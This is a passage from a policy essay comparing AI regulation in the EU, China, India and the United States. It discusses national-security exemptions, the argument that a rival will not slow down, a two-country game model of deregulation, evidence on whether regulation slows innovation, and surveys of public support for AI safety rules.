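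Supporters of the delay argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. But the delay also affects public authorities. If a European police force adopted software to assess the reliability of evidence, the high-risk duties for that software would start 16 months later than planned.

Kraus attributes much of democracies' retreat from safety to Trump's return, but French policy shows that American pressure was not the only cause. France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". A government may become less willing to regulate once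 it has a national company to protect.

### What China and India require

China regulates AI through several sets of rules. A company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must follow content rules. If its service could influence public opinion, it must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a 2023 draft of the rules would have required a licence for every service. The final version dropped that requirement but kept the filings, assessments and political content rules.

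China later tightened its rules on synthetic content. Since September 2025, it has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with visible labels and with hidden data in the file. The labels help people recognise fakes. The hidden data can also help the authorities identify the service that produced an anonymous satirical video.

A chatbot company must do more before a public launch in China than under American federal law, though American politicians who fear that regulation will hand China the lead sometimes give the impression that Chinese companies face no rules. Most of what China requires before launch concerns what the chatbot may say, and the country is more permissive on other matters. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, calls China's approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over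 American and European ones.

India has no general AI law. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary and include the principle of "innovation over restraint". The government argues that existing laws cover most harms, and presents AI mainly as a means of development. Its main new restrictions, from February 2026, require labels on synthetic content and give platforms three hours to obey an official removal order, down from 36. The short deadline may limit the spread of a dangerous fake, but it gives platforms little time to question an order to remove criticism of the government.

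China, India and the United States have all considered requiring companies to get permission before releasing AI models, then dropped the idea. In March 2024 India told companies to seek approval for under-tested models, but it withdrew the instruction within two weeks. China's filing requirement may differ little from licensing in practice, because a company there cannot safely ignore an official who is unhappy with its security assessment.

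### Exemptions for soldiers, spies and police

The EU's exemption is the most explicit. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private contractor runs them. The exemption depends on the purpose, so the Act applies if an army lends its face-recognition software to the police for ordinary law enforcement. But EU treaties leave national security to member states, which gives a government some room to describe the surveillance of activists as a security matter. The Act also does not stop European companies from exporting systems it bans in the EU.

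American federal rules for high-impact AI exempt national-security systems, and California's frontier AI law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. British ministers can certify that national security requires an exemption from parts of data-protection law. India's government can exempt its own agencies from the country's data-protection law on grounds that include public order, which is broad enough to cover the policing of demonstrations. China's generative AI rules apply to services for the public, so they appear not to cover a prison that runs a language model on its own servers.

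Security services that are exempt from an AI law still face other limits. A French court can hear a complaint about unlawful surveillance, and a parliamentary committee can question an intelligence chief. These protections are much weaker in China. But the exemptions give democracies another reason to avoid a summit text on surveillance, which might bind their own security services.

Military policy has also become more tolerant of risk. Kraus notes that a 2025 NATO plan calls for putting new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need and treats some procedural risk as part of rapid adoption.

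### The argument that a rival will not wait

Opponents of regulation often argue that advanced AI will bring military and economic power, that safety rules slow its development, and that China will not slow down to match. On this view, a country that keeps its safety rules would lose the lead and the chance to shape later rules. Senator Ted Cruz told Americans to "outrace" China in innovation and not to copy European regulation.

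Some people who take AI's dangers seriously also argue against pausing its development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned Congress in 2023 of grave threats from AI within two or three years, but also said that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. Companies have used similar reasoning against state regulation. In 2025 OpenAI said that such regulation could undermine national security, and Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.

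Abiri calls the policy of giving up oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts its goal of national security and argues that it fails on its own terms, for three reasons:

- **Leads are short.** The performance gap between leading American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country would give up lasting protection for a temporary advantage.
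- **Rules need not slow innovation.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors.
- **Deregulation makes a country less safe.** Abiri expects more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually systems that nobody can control.

The first reason has held up fairly well, since Raschka put the best open-weight model, a Chinese one, only about three months behind the best public models. But three months could matter a great deal in cyber defence, or if AI speeds up AI research enough for a small lead to grow. Rapid diffusion is also a problem for Abiri, because if dangerous abilities spread within months, strict rules for American developers will not protect Americans from a careless foreign developer for long. Screening synthetic DNA orders would still help then.

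Whether the third reason holds depends on the rule. A test for biological risk protects the country that requires it, while a duplicated reporting form may protect nobody. Abiri's argument is also weaker on China than on the United States because, as he acknowledges, Beijing's internal debates are closed to outsiders, who have to infer its motives from speeches and successive drafts.

Even if the race argument is right about frontier development, it does not justify weaker limits on police use of AI. Letting officers use face recognition to search for protesters does not help a company train a better model. A government could exempt frontier research from a burdensome rule and still regulate its own surveillance.

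### A two-country game

A simple game shows when the race argument holds. Countries A and B each decide whether to keep or drop their safety rules. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. *T* is a country's payoff if it alone drops its rules.

| | B keeps its rules | B drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its rules | 3, 3 | 0, *T* |
| A drops its rules | *T*, 0 | 1, 1 |

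Suppose *T* is 4. If B keeps its rules, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its rules, A gets 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. A therefore does better by dropping its rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept their rules. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister saw in military AI.

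Now suppose *T* is 2. A still does better to drop its rules if B does, but if B keeps them, A gets 3 by keeping its own and only 2 by dropping them. Each country is willing to keep its rules as long as it is confident that the other will. If *p* is the probability that B keeps its rules, A should keep its own when:

3*p* > *Tp* + (1 − *p*)

If *T* is 2, this is true when *p* is above one half. If *T* is 4, it is never true, even if A is certain that B will keep its rules.

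The dividing line is *T* = 3, where racing ahead alone is worth exactly as much as shared safety. Which side of it a real rivalry falls on depends on several facts:

- how much the rules slow development;
- how long a lead lasts, and whether the leader can turn it into lasting power;
- how much of the damage from an unsafe model falls on the country that built it.

Short leads and serious accidents at home push *T* down, while a lead that lets one country dominate the other pushes it up.

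Governments' beliefs about each other also matter. American officials might think *T* is 2 but suspect that Beijing thinks it is 4. They would then expect China to drop its rules and would drop their own, even though they would prefer to cooperate.

Abiri's argument also raises doubts about the 0 for a country that keeps its rules alone. If those rules protect it from its own companies' failures, its payoff might be 2. With *T* also at 2, each country would do better by keeping its rules whatever the other did, and neither would need a summit to do so.

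When *T* is 2, a summit can help countries trust each other more. Governments could publish test results in a common format, report incidents, or let foreign experts watch an evaluation. A non-binding declaration might be enough, because a country that trusts the others gains nothing by breaking it.

When *T* is 4, a country gains by cheating even if it is sure of its rival's restraint, so assurance is not enough and a summit would have to change the payoffs. As in arms control, the expected penalty would have to exceed the gain from cheating, which is 1 here. Repeated meetings could also help. If one breach would end the agreement for good, a country that cheated would gain 1 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year. Governments would then do better by keeping the agreement if they value each year at least a third as much as the one before. This works only if they can detect a breach,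 and the AI summits have no system for doing so.

The numbers are invented, and real governments can keep some rules and drop others. The game is also a poor model of repression, because a ruler who uses AI to find dissidents benefits whether or not other countries limit their own police.

### Do safety rules slow innovation?

Nobody has yet measured how much frontier AI laws slow innovation. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the main duties under New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect. Studies of how other kinds of regulation affect innovation have had mixed results.

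The strongest evidence that regulation harms innovation comes from privacy law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been intrusive or little used, but the fall in new ones suggests that useful products disappeared too. But the regulation applied to almost every app developer, while frontier AI laws apply to a few very large companies that can afford lawyers.

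Thresholds can also discourage innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French companies, which face many extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. Companies just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, and the researchers estimated that the rules reduced total innovation by about 5 per cent. State AI laws also have size thresholds, but an AI company is unlikely to give up a stronger model to avoid publishing a safety plan.

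A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which Abiri cites, found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, but both companies received generous public support, so their success cannot be attributed to regulation alone. Evidence that investors favour regulated markets also proves little, because large, rich markets tend to attract both investment and regulation.

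OpenAI warned about state regulation in 2025 but has since endorsed the approach shared by the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This suggests that OpenAI does not expect the rules to make it lose its lead. But a leading company may also benefit from rules that smaller competitors find harder to follow.

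The review period in Trump's order gives a rough idea of the possible delay. If a review held up a release for its full length, a 90-day review would erase a public lead of about three months, and a 30-day review would erase a third of it. Research would be delayed less, because a company can use the finished model internally and work on the next one while the government tests it.

Moving too quickly can also cause harm. In a September 2026 discussion, published as *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026), Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations gave the example of a data centre in Memphis that had harmed people living nearby. She said that permitting rules already existed, but officials had cut the permitting process short in the rush to build.

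### What the public wants

Most Americans prefer AI safety rules to faster development when asked to choose. Gallup surveyed about 3,100 US adults from a randomly recruited panel in spring 2025. Eighty per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favoured keeping the rules.

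In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. In a British survey of about 3,500 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier.

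The broadest survey, led by Nicole Gillespie of the University of Melbourne, reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China and India, in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI regulation was necessary, and 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate. Its online samples in poorer countries probably overrepresent educated people in cities, and people in China may be cautious about criticising official policy.

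These surveys are weak evidence about the race argument. Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not a rival that might take the lead, and mentioning one might reduce support for rules. All four surveys came before the hacking incidents of 2026, which may have increased support for regulation. Their questions were about AI in general, so the results cannot show whether people would accept the exemptions their governments have given to soldiers, intelligence agencies and police.
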